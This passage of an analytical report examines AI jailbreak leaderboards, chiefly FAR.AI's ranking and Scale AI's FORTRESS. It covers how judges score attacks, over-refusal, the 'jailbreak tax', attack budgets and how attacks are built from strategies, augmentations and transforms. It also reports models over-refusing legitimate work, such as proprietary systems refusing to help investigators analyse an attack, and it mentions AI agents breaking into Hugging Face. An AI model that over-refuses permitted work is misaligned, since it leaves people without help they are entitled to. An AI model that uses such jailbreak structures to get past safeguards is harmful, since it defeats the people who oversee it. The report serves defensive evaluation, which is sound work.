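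Builders of common policies have tried to choose harms that companies already agree to guard against. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a leaderboard retired in January 2025, used its own definitions of harm and covered subjects where providers would generally agree that models need safeguards. For the later benchmark, Knight and colleagues based their categories on American and international law and consulted the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic. FAR.AI chose the domains where developers had already worked most on safeguards.

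FAR.AI can also use its results from tests without attacks to answer a developer who objects to the common policy. If a system refuses a request made without an attack, its developer can hardly claim that the answer was allowed, unless it considers the refusal a mistake. A common policy therefore seems the fairer basis for ranking, at least for requests that every system already refuses. For other requests, a leaderboard could add a separate column that measures each system against its developer's own rules.

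That column would require developers to state their rules in detail. Gleave wants them to publish the rubrics they use to grade the severity of jailbreaks, so that the shared parts can become a standard and the rest can be debated publicly. The industry has begun to do this for cybersecurity. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Frontier Model Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has released a draft rating system for jailbreaks. The draft is open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

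The draft grades a jailbreak from zero to three on how much capability it gives the attacker, how many kinds of attack it supports, and how easy it is to deploy and to discover. Capability gain matters most, and a jailbreak that offers nothing better than existing tools scores zero on it, even if the model has plainly broken its rules. FAR.AI's count doesn't compare jailbreaks with existing tools, so help that an attacker could easily find elsewhere counts as much as help available nowhere else. If developers adopt the Forum's approach, they may give low priority to fixing some of FAR.AI's universal cyber jailbreaks.

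### Why refused legitimate requests should count

Over-refusal means refusing legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones. A leaderboard that counts only harmful answers gives a perfect score to a system that refuses everything. More realistically, it rewards developers for refusing more than necessary. FAR.AI's first edition does not measure over-refusal. Gleave himself says that a wide safety margin around dangerous subjects makes a system much easier to defend.

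Developers can accept filters that also block some legitimate requests in fields that earn them little, such as advanced biology. In cybersecurity, filters have to be more precise, because legitimate coding work often looks like an attack and coding agents bring in much of the revenue. A leaderboard that ignores over-refusal therefore puts developers at a disadvantage in the domains where they have tried hardest to keep their models useful.

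Over-refusal can also hinder people who work to prevent harm. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, investigators had to analyse the attack with an open-weight model because proprietary ones refused to help, according to Gleave. Even a low rate of over-refusal affects many people, because most users are innocent. If one biology request in 10,000 were malicious, a filter that wrongly refused 1% of legitimate requests would turn away about 100 of them for every malicious request it received (own arithmetic).

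FAR.AI's ranking does not measure how many legitimate requests each model refuses. This omission matters most at the top, where Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied but may differ a good deal in how many they refuse.

### FORTRESS and its two scores

FORTRESS pairs every harmful request with a harmless one on a similar subject. In one pair, both requests are for a laboratory protocol, one concerning a nerve agent and the other aspirin. A model that refuses both is probably reacting to the subject or form of the request rather than the danger.

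The benchmark has 1,010 harmful prompts, of which 500 are public. Of the public prompts, 180 are about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 132 are about political violence and terrorism, and 188 are about criminal and financial activities. Human red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, wrote the prompts in March and April 2025, and another expert reviewed each one. The red-teamers built the attack into the wording of each prompt, whereas FAR.AI keeps its requests separate from its attacks. Each prompt is therefore a fixed attack in a single message.

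An attack written while testing one model may work unusually well on related models. To limit this bias, the attack writers divided their work about equally among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a group of other developers.

Each model gets two scores from 0 to 100, and lower is better for both. For the risk score, AI judges answer four to seven yes-or-no questions about the harmful content of each response. The percentage of "yes" answers is that response's score, and the model's risk score is the average over all harmful prompts. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless requests that the model refuses.

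Knight and colleagues tested 26 models on the public prompts and found that models with lower risk usually refused more harmless requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, 14.09, and the highest over-refusal score, 21.8. DeepSeek-R1 was at the other extreme, with a risk score of 78.05 and an over-refusal score of 0.60 (the paper's abstract says 0.06, apparently by mistake). Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash were exceptions to the trade-off, with worse than median scores on both measures.

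Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard also uses the private prompts. In September 2026 it had 57 entries, with risk scores from 8.24 to 74.39. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, now scores 12.96 and shares third place. Some newer models do worse, including Meta's Muse Spark at 20.22 and Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning at 20.52.

Many of the harmless requests behind the over-refusal score ask for historical or educational information and are easy to tell from the harmful ones. A system could answer all of these and still refuse a vaccine researcher whose questions are much more like the harmful requests, so the score probably understates how often systems refuse specialists. Gleave says that independent researchers lack good collections of requests that a model should not refuse, and questions from working specialists would be the most useful addition.

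### How over-refusal changes the ranking

The leaderboard ranks models by risk alone and shows the over-refusal score in brackets, so a model that refused everything would still come first, with an over-refusal score of 100. The order changes if over-refusal counts towards the rank. The next table adds the two scores for four models in four ways, and the lowest total ranks first. "Thinking" marks a version with reasoning switched on. The first two columns of scores come from Scale AI, and the totals were calculated for this report.

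| Model | Risk | Over-refusal | Total, risk counted five times | Total, risk counted twice | Total, equal weights | Total, over-refusal counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 | 85.87 | 46.99 | 34.03 | 76.17 |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 | 87.47 | 39.44 | 23.43 | 38.27 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 18.06 | 5.24 | 95.54 | 41.36 | 23.30 | 33.78 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89 | 125.69 | 51.41 | 26.65 | 30.43 |

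Which model ranks first depends on how the risk and over-refusal scores are weighted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks first on risk alone, but with equal weights it ranks last of the four and ninth among the 26 models for which Scale gives both scores. It beats o3 only if risk is weighted at least 4.5 times as heavily as over-refusal. If risk is weighted more than about 6.1 times as heavily, a system that refused every request would beat them all (own arithmetic).

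These weights depend on a value judgement that testing cannot settle. A hospital choosing a model for its researchers may care greatly about over-refusal, while a government worried about chemical weapons may accept a lot of it. A combined score, such as the index that Artificial Analysis publishes, is easy to read but uses the same weights for everyone. It can also hide seriously weak safeguards, because a model can offset them by answering harmless questions well.

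Scoring risk and usefulness separately lets readers apply their own weights. Of the 26 models, 18 are worse than some other model on one score and no better on the other (own arithmetic), so no positive weights could rank any of them first. Only the other eight involve a trade-off between risk and usefulness.

Knight and colleagues plot their results on two such axes and divide the chart at the median of each score. This shows how a model compares with the others tested, but the boundaries move whenever the group changes. If Scale added several very weak models, a mediocre one could move into the low-risk half without improving. Fixed limits would avoid this. A board that needs a single ranking could publish a ceiling on over-refusal and rank only the models below it by risk. With a ceiling of 10%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would drop out and o3 would lead the 26. The choice of ceiling is still a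 value judgement, but readers can see it and disagree with it.

### Publishing the requests or keeping them private

If testers publish their requests, chemists can say which ones are harmless, other researchers can repeat the test, and developers can dispute particular items. The disagreement among FAR.AI's experts shows why such checking is useful. But a developer can train a model to refuse the published requests, which would improve its score without making it much safer against new ones.

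Publishing a list of dangerous requests can itself be dangerous. Gleave thinks that much of a cyber set could be public because people already know which activities are offensive, and the hard part is covering borderline cases. He is more cautious about biology, where knowing what to look for can be much of the difficulty. If an expert has worked out why a particular genetic change would be dangerous, publishing a request about it reveals the idea even if every model refuses to answer. He favours developers sharing such material privately.

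Knight and colleagues published half of their prompts and kept the rest private. They acknowledged that the public half might help people misuse models, but judged the benefit to defensive research greater. The split also offers a way to detect training on the public prompts. If the board's scores are plain averages over all 1,010 prompts, DeepSeek-R1 would have a risk score of about 70.8 on the private prompts, compared with 78.05 on the public ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have 11.9, compared with 14.09 (own arithmetic). Both models came out before the prompts did, so the private prompts are probably a little easier to handle safely. A newer model that did clearly better on the public prompts would therefore be suspected of having trained on them.

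FAR.AI gives an unredacted version of its report only to governments, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers who ask for it. This keeps operational details from most would-be attackers. It does less to stop developers from training their models on the test requests, because FAR.AI also sent affected developers full transcripts of successful attacks, which include the requests used. A leaderboard that shares such material with the companies it ranks needs new requests for its next edition.

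## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

FAR.AI's test produced too many answers for people to read, so a program had to decide which of them gave harmful help. Researchers call such a procedure a judge, whether a program or a person carries it out. A judge's mistakes affect the ranking, because safeguards look weaker than they are when it counts harmless answers as harmful, and stronger when it misses harmful ones.

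### Why searching for refusals fails

The simplest judge searches each answer for refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. This works only if a model either refuses outright or does everything the user asks. Developers now train models to answer the safe part of a request and leave out the rest. If a user asks how to make a toxic gas, such a model might explain why the gas is dangerous and how factories detect leaks, but not how to produce it. That answer contains no refusal phrase, so the judge would record a success even though the attacker got nothing useful. A leaderboard that relied on this method would rank a developer lower for training its model to give helpful, safe answers.

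A judge can also mistake a successful attack for a refusal, because a model may apologise and then give the instructions anyway. Timm and colleagues told their human labellers to count an answer as a jailbreak if it opens with a refusal but then gives usable instructions, and not to count one that opens with "Sure, here's how" but never gives them. For FORTRESS, Scale AI likewise rejects "brittle keyword-based checks" and instead writes its judges' questions separately for each request.

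### FAR.AI's three scores

FAR.AI's judge is OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, which gives each answer three scores between 0 and 1. The compliance score measures how fully the answer does what the request asked, and the relevance score measures whether it addresses the attacker's actual goal. The rubric score is the share of harmful details on a prepared list that the answer contains. An answer counts as harmful help only if it scores at least 0.75 on both compliance and relevance and at least 0.5 on the rubric.

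Each score can catch answers that the others might miss. An attack can confuse a model so much that it gives detailed help with a different harmful task, which would score well on compliance but not on relevance. A general lecture on the right subject is relevant but doesn't comply. The rubric is meant to catch fluent answers that seem compliant and relevant but contain few of the details someone would need.

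To write the rubrics, the researchers collected ten answers to each request from the jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro that had helped write the requests. They discarded answers that did not comply, had the same model extract the key information from the rest, and sorted it into harmful and harmless topics. Only the harmful topics count towards the score, so a safe partial answer gets no credit for background science. The rubric threshold is lower than the other two because each rubric is deliberately broad, and an answer can be dangerous without covering all of it.

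This method makes the rubrics depend on one open-weight model's answers. If DeepSeek made the same mistake in several answers, that mistake could end up on the list. A stronger model that gave a correct but different procedure might then score below 0.5.

Requiring an answer to pass all three scores produces fewer false alarms but more misses. If each score passed 90% of the truly harmful answers, and the scores' errors were independent, only 73% would pass all three (own arithmetic). The pass-or-fail rule also ignores partial help. An answer with 45% of the harmful details does not count at all on FAR.AI's board, whereas FORTRESS would add a proportionate amount to the model's risk score.

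### How often the judge is wrong

To check the judge, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand. They first labelled ten answers together to agree on how to apply the guidelines. Two people independently labelled a fifth of the sample, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. Kappa is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance predicts, and 1 when they always agree. A kappa of 0.80 corresponds to the same label on about 90% of answers (this report's calculation, assuming that both labellers found jailbreaks at the rate in the whole sample).

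The judge initially disagreed with the human labels on 84 of the 600 answers. In 74 of these, only the labeller had flagged a jailbreak, and in the other ten, only the judge had. Reviewers then labelled all 84 again without knowing either verdict. They sided with the judge on 18 and with the original labeller on 66. After these corrections, the judge agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of the answers. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

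The second review makes the judge look somewhat better than a full review might have, because nobody rechecked the 516 answers where the judge and the labeller had agreed. Rechecking only disagreements can only lower the error count. If reviewers had overturned 3% of those 516 labels, they would have found about 15 new errors, nearly as many as the 18 they removed (own arithmetic). Before the review, the judge had agreed with the labellers on 86% of answers, slightly less often than two labellers agreed with each other.

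The labellers were experts in attacking models, not in chemistry or biology. Under the guidelines, they had to assess whether an answer to a technical request was specific and consistent enough for a specialist to check. This is a sensible question for non-specialists, but it means neither the judge nor the people who checked it established whether the instructions would work.

### Which models the sample covered

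The sample contained answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was also one of the four flagship models in the ranking. The sample had 400 answers from Gemini and Grok together, balanced between those the judge had counted as jailbreaks and those it had not. It also had 100 answers each from Claude and GPT, drawn at random because attacks on these models rarely succeeded.

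The miss rate is the share of real jailbreaks that the judge overlooks, so estimating it requires some real jailbreaks. The labellers found none among the Claude answers. They found five among the GPT answers, all missed by the judge, but the reviewers decided that none of the five was a jailbreak. The judge's miss rate on these two developers' models is therefore unknown.

Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's errors do not affect comparisons between models, because the error rates were similar across them. The evidence supports this for Gemini and Grok 4.3, where the judge missed 24.7% and 23.0% of jailbreaks, but can't support it for Claude and GPT. The 200 random answers show that the judge was not overlooking large numbers of jailbreaks on those two models. Each model's 100 answers contained no jailbreaks, so the true share for each is probably below about 3% (own arithmetic). Either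 model could still have a single universal jailbreak. If one attack in 1,500 worked perfectly and every attack contributed equally, its answers would make up 0.07% of the total, and a sample of 100 would very likely contain none (own arithmetic).

### What the misses do to the 75% bar

A miss rate of 23.6% seems alarming for a test that requires 75% success, because even a perfect attack, one that obtained harmful help on all 72 requests, would average only about 76%. The table shows the judge's error rates by domain and what they would mean for a perfect attack if the misses fell at random. I calculated the last two columns myself.

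| Domain | Real jailbreaks missed | Harmless answers flagged | Average score of a perfect attack | Chance that it reaches 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 19.0% | 7.6% | 81% | 92% |
| Biological | 33.3% | 0% | 67% | 8% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 22.9% | 2.2% | 77% | 72% |
| Explosive | 26.9% | 1.2% | 73% | 41% |
| Cyber | 11.4% | 0% | 89% | over 99% |

In biology, a perfect attack would usually fail, yet FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks among its 500 expert attacks on Grok 4.3. If the misses were random, about 120 of the 500 attacks would have had to be perfect for ten to pass. Even if all 500 had worked on 90% of the requests, only about three would have passed (own arithmetic). In explosives, a perfect attack would fail more than half the time, but random search still found universal jailbreaks on both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5.

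Luck could be the explanation, especially in explosives. The biology estimate also rests on only 60 real jailbreaks, so the true miss rate could plausibly be as low as 23%, and at that rate a perfect attack would average 77%. But the more likely explanation is that the misses were spread unevenly.

The harmful answers that the judge misses might cluster on certain requests, for example where a short answer is enough but the rubric lists many details. In biology, there can be at most 18 requests out of 72 on which the judge always misses harmful answers, because each of the ten jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 succeeded on at least 54 (own arithmetic).

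The judge's misses may also come mainly from weak attacks. Of the 400 Gemini and Grok answers, the judge flagged 194, and 188 of those were real jailbreaks. Of the 206 it did not flag, 58 were real jailbreaks. If those proportions held for every attack, the judge would miss 9% of the real successes of an attack whose answers it flagged 75% of the time, and 72% for an attack whose answers it flagged 10% of the time (own arithmetic). It could then miss many individual harmful answers but few universal jailbreaks. However, the proportions probably vary, because an unflagged answer to a strong attack is more likely to be harmful than an unflagged answer to a weak one.

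This also means that the miss rate in the full test may differ from 23.6%. The researchers chose roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers, but most answers in the full test were probably unflagged because most random attacks failed.

The judge's misses probably make FAR.AI's counts too low, more so in biology than in cyber. Gemini and Grok 4.5 may therefore look stronger in biology than they are, although their filters do block most plain biological requests. A modest improvement in the safeguards could also explain the fall from ten universal biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 to none on Grok 4.5. If the misses are random, reducing an attack's real success rate from 100% to 90% would lower its chance of passing from 8% to less than 1% (own arithmetic).

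False alarms are a much smaller problem. Even in chemistry, which has the highest false-alarm rate, an attack would need to work on about 92% of requests to average a score of 75% after both kinds of error (own arithmetic). The judge is therefore unlikely to have scored many weak attacks as universal jailbreaks, and its errors do little to weaken the finding that Gemini and Grok 4.5 are vulnerable.

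### What a better validation would sample

The ranking depends on whether whole attacks pass the 75% bar, so a better validation would check whole attacks as well as individual answers. The researchers could label all 72 answers from each of ten attacks that scored just below the bar. That would be 720 answers, only slightly more than they labelled for the existing check, and it would show how many of the ten were universal jailbreaks that the judge had missed. Labelling several attacks' answers to the same request would also show whether the judge's misses cluster on certain requests.

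The labelled answers should come from the systems and settings in the final ranking. Real jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are rare, so a random sample of their answers would waste most of the labellers' time. Checking the unflagged answers that came closest to being flagged, such as those that passed two of the three scores, would be more useful. Anthropic and OpenAI could also supply harmful answers from versions of their models without safeguards, so FAR.AI could measure how often the judge flags harmful help written in each model's style.

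Reviewers should recheck the disagreements and a random share of the agreements, and specialists should label some of the technical answers. The researchers should then weight the results to match the proportions of flagged and unflagged answers in the full test.

### Whether jailbroken answers are accurate

FAR.AI counts specific, relevant instructions as harmful help even if they are wrong. This standard is looser than Davies's description of a universal jailbreak, which requires the information to be accurate. The difference matters more if a jailbreak makes a model less competent, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax.

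The jailbreak tax is hard to measure on dangerous requests, because few people can tell whether instructions for a weapon are correct, and nobody should test them. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama models to refuse questions on biology or mathematics, then jailbroke the models and checked their answers. The tax is the fall in accuracy divided by the original accuracy. Refusals don't count as wrong answers, so the measure separates the quality of the answers from how often the attack obtains them.

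The loss of accuracy varied greatly between eight attacks. On school mathematics problems, the largest loss was 92%. One Llama model that originally got 93.9% of these problems right lost 91% of that accuracy, which left it with about 8% (own arithmetic). Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, so the models still had the ability to answer correctly. An attack's success rate did not predict how much accuracy fell. The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safeguards by rewording mathematics problems to mention harmful subjects. Some attacks got the model to answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

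Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion about newer models. They tested five Claude models with 28 jailbreaks, most from experienced attackers, on five multiple-choice science tests, mainly in biology. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the strongest, Opus 4.6, lost 7.7% with reasoning at its maximum.

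Most of Opus 4.6's average loss of accuracy came from one test, on planning DNA cloning, where its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. On the other four tests, it lost about 3.5% on average (own arithmetic). The strongest attack, which was adaptive, got past Anthropic's deployed filter on at least 92% of 25 harmful biology prompts. It was also among the attacks that damaged answers least, reducing the models' accuracy on the harmless tests by less than 5%.

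The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. The attacks that reduced accuracy most in the tests by Nikolić and colleagues were adaptive, and repeated revision can distort a question until even a very capable model lacks the information to answer it correctly. The jailbreaks in the Anthropic study kept the whole question, so a stronger model could recover it and answer well. If this explanation is right, a more capable model loses less accuracy to prompts that are hard to understand, but not to damaged questions. FAR.AI's relevance score should already exclude many answers to damaged questions, so the newer Anthropic results are the better guide to FAR.AI's jailbreaks.

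But those results have limits. Zhu and colleagues studied only Claude models, whereas FAR.AI found its universal jailbreaks on Gemini and Grok. Zhu and colleagues also used harmless questions, and most of their jailbreaks do not defeat current filters. For each jailbreak, they reported the result for the best of ten phrasings of the question. They chose that phrasing by checking the answers, which an attacker often could not do.

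Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues had a version of Opus 4.6 without safeguards carry out open-ended biology research with tools, and nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average. They had adapted the jailbreaks to this setting only crudely, so a skilled attacker might lose less performance. Timm and colleagues overstate the study's evidence when they cite it as indicating that the tax "disappears" as models improve.

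### What a board misses without checking accuracy

Small losses matter more when someone needs many correct answers in a row. Suppose any error in a ten-step procedure ruins it. A 7.7% loss at each step would cut the chance of getting all ten right to 45% of what it would be without the jailbreak. A 33.1% loss would cut it to about 2% (own arithmetic, assuming independent errors and no checking). FAR.AI's judge could score both models' answers as equally successful, since wrong steps can be just as detailed as right ones.

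A board that ignores accuracy may overstate the danger of a weak model that gives confident but wrong instructions. Developers also can't use it to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. According to Tom's Hardware, the Frontier Model Forum's draft rating system gives a jailbreak its highest mark for capability gain when the jailbroken model performs about as well as one without safeguards. FAR.AI's three scores can't identify those jailbreaks because they don't compare the jailbroken model's performance with its normal performance.

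FAR.AI could test whether each universal jailbreak leaves the model's abilities intact by combining it with harmless questions from the same field and comparing the model's accuracy with and without the attack. With 100 questions for each of the 81 universal jailbreaks that random search found on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, this would take 8,100 attacked prompts (own arithmetic), a small addition to the several hundred thousand already sent. This basic check would not prove that the harmful answers were right. Timm and colleagues plan to assess capability more in later versions.

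Such a check could only remove jailbreaks from the count. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have none, so neither Gemini nor Grok could move above them. The order of Gemini and Grok could change if many of Grok's 63 jailbreaks turned out to produce unreliable answers and most of Gemini's 18 did not.

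## Giving every developer the same attacker

Even with a reliable judge, a leaderboard's results depend on how hard the attacker tried. A system that withstands an afternoon of copied prompts may still fail within a week against a specialist, so comparing two developers is unfair if one's system faced only the copied prompts and the other's faced the specialist. The attack budget describes the resources the attacker had.

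### What an attack budget contains

| Part of the budget | What it covers | What FAR.AI allowed in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | API fees, wages and computing | Whatever the shared list of attacks cost on each system |
| Queries | How many attacked requests the tester may send | 60,000 per system in the first stage, and more where attacks advanced (own arithmetic) |
| Elapsed time | How long the attacker may keep trying | One week per system |
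| Skill | The experience of the people and the quality of their tools | A program composing attacks at random, and one experienced attacker |
| Access | The route to the system, and any filters switched off for the tester | Ordinary text requests through the developer's API |
| Knowledge of the defence | What the attacker knows beforehand and can learn from refusals | Mostly public methods and general experience, with no revision after a refusal |

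An attacker can often substitute one part of the budget for another. One who knows how a filter works needs fewer queries, and one with enough money can have a program try a huge number of prompts instead of hiring an expert. Developers can run far more of these automated searches than outsiders can. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which is about 80 years on a single chip (own arithmetic).

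### Three meanings of a fair attack

The simplest way to treat developers equally is to run the same list of attacks on every system. Anyone with the list can repeat the test, and if the settings match, any difference in the results must come from the systems. But a shared list favours developers who have already seen the attacks on it. Suppose two systems have equally many weaknesses, but one developer has fixed all those exposed by public collections of attacks. A list drawn from these collections would make that developer look much stronger, although a new attack might work equally well on both systems.

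The same could happen with attacks from a tester's own experience. Adam Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that his team learns through trial and error which methods work in its testing engagements. A developer that took part in one may have fixed its safeguards against the team's favourite methods before the leaderboard existed. Its safeguards would then be better against those methods, but its score may overstate how well they resist others.

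A tester can instead spend the same effort on each system and adapt the attacks freely. This is closer to what a criminal would do, but the result depends on when the tester stops. Davies said in his talk that his team took from about 30 minutes to about five hours to jailbreak recent models from different providers. With a ten-minute limit, the team would have jailbroken none of these models. With a one-hour limit, it would have jailbroken the weakest but not the strongest, and with a ten-hour limit, it would have jailbroken them all.

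Effort that is equal in one unit can also be unequal in another. If one API charges five times as much per query as another, the same money buys a fifth as many attempts, so the higher price makes its safeguards look stronger. People also get better at attacking as they work, so the last system they test faces a more skilled attacker than the first.

The third option is to report the best attack anyone has found for each system. Real attackers share methods, so this may be the most realistic measure of what a determined person could obtain. But it penalises popular systems, which more people try to break, while an obscure system with weak safeguards may have no known jailbreak because nobody has looked. It also hides most of the differences between developers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.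 A board using that standard would give them all the same result unless it also reported how hard each jailbreak was to find.

FAR.AI ran the same attacks on every developer's system. This is sensible for a minimum standard, because no developer can complain that a rival had an easier test. Spending equal effort on attacking each system is better for comparing systems that all meet the standard.

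### How FAR.AI composed its attacks

The 67 techniques on FAR.AI's list are building blocks, and few of them work alone. Timm and colleagues sort them by role:

- 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request.
- 21 augmentations, which add supporting material around it.
- 17 transforms, which change the form of the content.
- 6 follow-ups, which are prepared messages sent after the model's first answer.

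Each variant has one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transform and at most one follow-up. The researchers allowed only one transform because models often cannot read a prompt that has been through several.

The researchers usually rewrote the public techniques they collected because they expected developers to have blocked exact copies of well-known prompts. The test therefore measures whether a developer has fixed the underlying weakness rather than only blocking those prompts.

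The program that built the 1,000 random variants spread them evenly over the core strategies, about 43 for each (own arithmetic), and chose everything else at random. The expert also had to give each core strategy an equal share, about 22 variants (own arithmetic), but could choose what to combine with it. The expert repeatedly used blocks with a good record and left out those that seemed unlikely to help. The equal shares were meant to make the expert test many kinds of attack instead of 500 versions of the best one.

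### Three stages of testing

Running all 1,500 variants on all 360 harmful requests against four systems would have taken 2.16 million attacked requests (own arithmetic). FAR.AI reduced the number by dropping weak variants early:

1. Every variant faced eight requests in each domain, or 40 in all. It advanced in a domain if it obtained real help on at least four of the eight.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in that domain and needed at least 12 successes.
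3. Those that remained faced all 72 requests in the domain and needed at least 54 successes to count as universal.

Half the requests at each stage came from the technical set and half from the set that states a harmful aim. The researchers applied the thresholds separately for each system and domain, so an attack that worked only on cyber requests to Grok 4.5 advanced only for that system and domain. The first stage used 240,000 attacked requests across the four systems, by this report's calculation, and the later stages concentrated on the systems that had shown weaknesses.

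Early screening could discard a good attack by chance, but this should have been rare. If the eight requests were a random sample, a variant that succeeds on exactly 54 of the 72 requests would fail the first stage about 2% of the time, and would be even less likely to fail the second (own arithmetic). Letting a weak attack through the first stage is more likely. A variant that works on only 30% of requests would pass that stage nearly one time in five (own arithmetic), but it could not pass the final test on all 72.

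### What the program and the expert found

The counts of universal jailbreaks are easier to compare as hit rates, because the expert composed only half as many variants as the program. The rates and ratios below were calculated for this report.

| Model | Random variants | Hit rate | Expert variants | Hit rate | Expert rate divided by random rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 6.3% | 385 of 500 | 77% | 12 |
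| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 1.8% | 231 of 500 | 46% | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0% | 0 of 500 | 0% | none |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0% | 0 of 500 | 0% | none |

At these rates, someone trying random variants would need about 16 attempts on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone with the expert's list would need one or two (own arithmetic). Timm and colleagues write that the expert found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks, but that figure compares raw counts, so it understates the expert's advantage per attack.

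The expert's variants also narrow the gap between Gemini and Grok. Grok's hit rate is 3.5 times Gemini's under random search, but 1.7 times Gemini's with the expert's variants (own arithmetic). Gemini's safeguards therefore have a much smaller advantage over Grok's against a skilled attacker than against a clumsy one. A leaderboard that ran only the random test would exaggerate the difference for readers who worry mainly about experts.

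The 12-fold and 26-fold ratios don't measure how much better the expert's attacks were. FAR.AI counts only variants that pass the 75% bar, so a moderate improvement in many variants can produce a large rise in the count. For example, if the success rates of a set of attacks followed a bell curve with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 16 points, about 6% of the attacks would pass. Raising every success rate by 20 points would increase that share to about 38%, more than six times as many (own arithmetic).

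The expert did better partly by leaving out blocks that didn't help. Timm and colleagues found that the program often included some blocks that the expert never used, and that these had almost no effect or reduced an attack's chance of success. The program could not learn to avoid them because it did not use the results of its earlier attempts. Even a beginner would probably notice which blocks were failing after a few dozen attempts, so the random hit rates are those of an unusually passive attacker.

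The expert's jailbreaks also worked in more domains. Most of those found at random worked in only one, while many more of the expert's worked in three or more. Gleave thinks that people are better than automated searches at recognising a method that will carry over to new requests, and that the searches tend to exploit one narrow success.

### What the 0.93 correlation means

Timm and colleagues also asked whether the expert succeeded in the same places as the program. They took the two weak systems in each of the five domains, which gives ten combinations, and compared the average success rates of the random and expert variants. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.93. This statistic compares two orderings of the same items:

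ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of items, and d is the difference between an item's positions in the two orderings. A value of 1 means the orderings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For ten items without ties, 0.93 corresponds to a Σd² of about 12, so a typical combination moved by about one place (own arithmetic).

The researchers conclude that the expert's choices strengthen attacks on weaknesses that random search already exposes, and do not uncover different ones. The correlation supports the first claim better than the second. It shows that a developer can use random search, which takes few resources, to find the domains that most need work. But both sets of attacks used the same 67 blocks, so the correlation cannot show what an expert would find with other methods. Two attacks can also succeed in the same domain for different reasons, which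 an average success rate would not reveal.

The ten combinations also come from only two systems. Both defended biology much better than the other domains, which by itself raises the correlation. The calculation excludes Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it doesn't show whether an expert and a random search would find the same weaknesses in the systems where weaknesses are hardest to find.

### What one expert can represent

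One person composed all 500 expert variants. Their 77% hit rate on Grok 4.5 with fixed attacks shows that experience matters greatly, and others could presumably match it. But one person's results don't show what experts usually achieve or how much they vary. A second expert might have reached 50% or 90%.

FAR.AI's rules also limited this expert. The variants were not tailored to any particular system or domain, and Timm and colleagues expect that tailoring them would have produced even more universal jailbreaks. The expert had to use weak core strategies as often as strong ones and could not revise an attack after it failed. The results on Gemini and Grok are therefore better read as a minimum for what a skilled person could do.

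Testing with several experts would show how much the ranking depends on who writes the attacks. If each composed 100 variants independently, five experts would produce a set as large as FAR.AI's, and the board could publish five hit rates per system. Competitions can bring in many more people. AISI ran a public competition with Gray Swan and compared models using attacks selected from it, so every system faced the same attacks. But competitors are trying to win prizes, so they may concentrate on whichever systems look easiest.

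### Why FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks

Timm and colleagues excluded all adaptive attacks (they call them "dynamic"), which change in response to the target's answers. The prepared follow-ups on FAR.AI's list extend a conversation but still count as fixed, because their wording does not depend on those answers. A prompt that another model has rewritten once, without access to the target's answer, also counts as fixed.

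The researchers say they left out adaptive attacks mainly because of cost. Each attack needs its own search against a live system, which they consider affordable for a handful of prompts but not for many variants and hundreds of requests. They also wanted a minimum standard that covers attacks people can find cheaply.

The cost argument is convincing only if adaptive attacks have to fit into the same design, which would mean revising all 1,500 variants. A board could instead run one adaptive search per system in each domain, or 20 searches for four systems and five domains, and test only the best attack from each search on the full set of requests. Those searches might still be expensive, and their results would depend more on luck than results from a long fixed list. The board could repeat the searches to reduce the effect of luck, or begin with a single domain to limit the cost.

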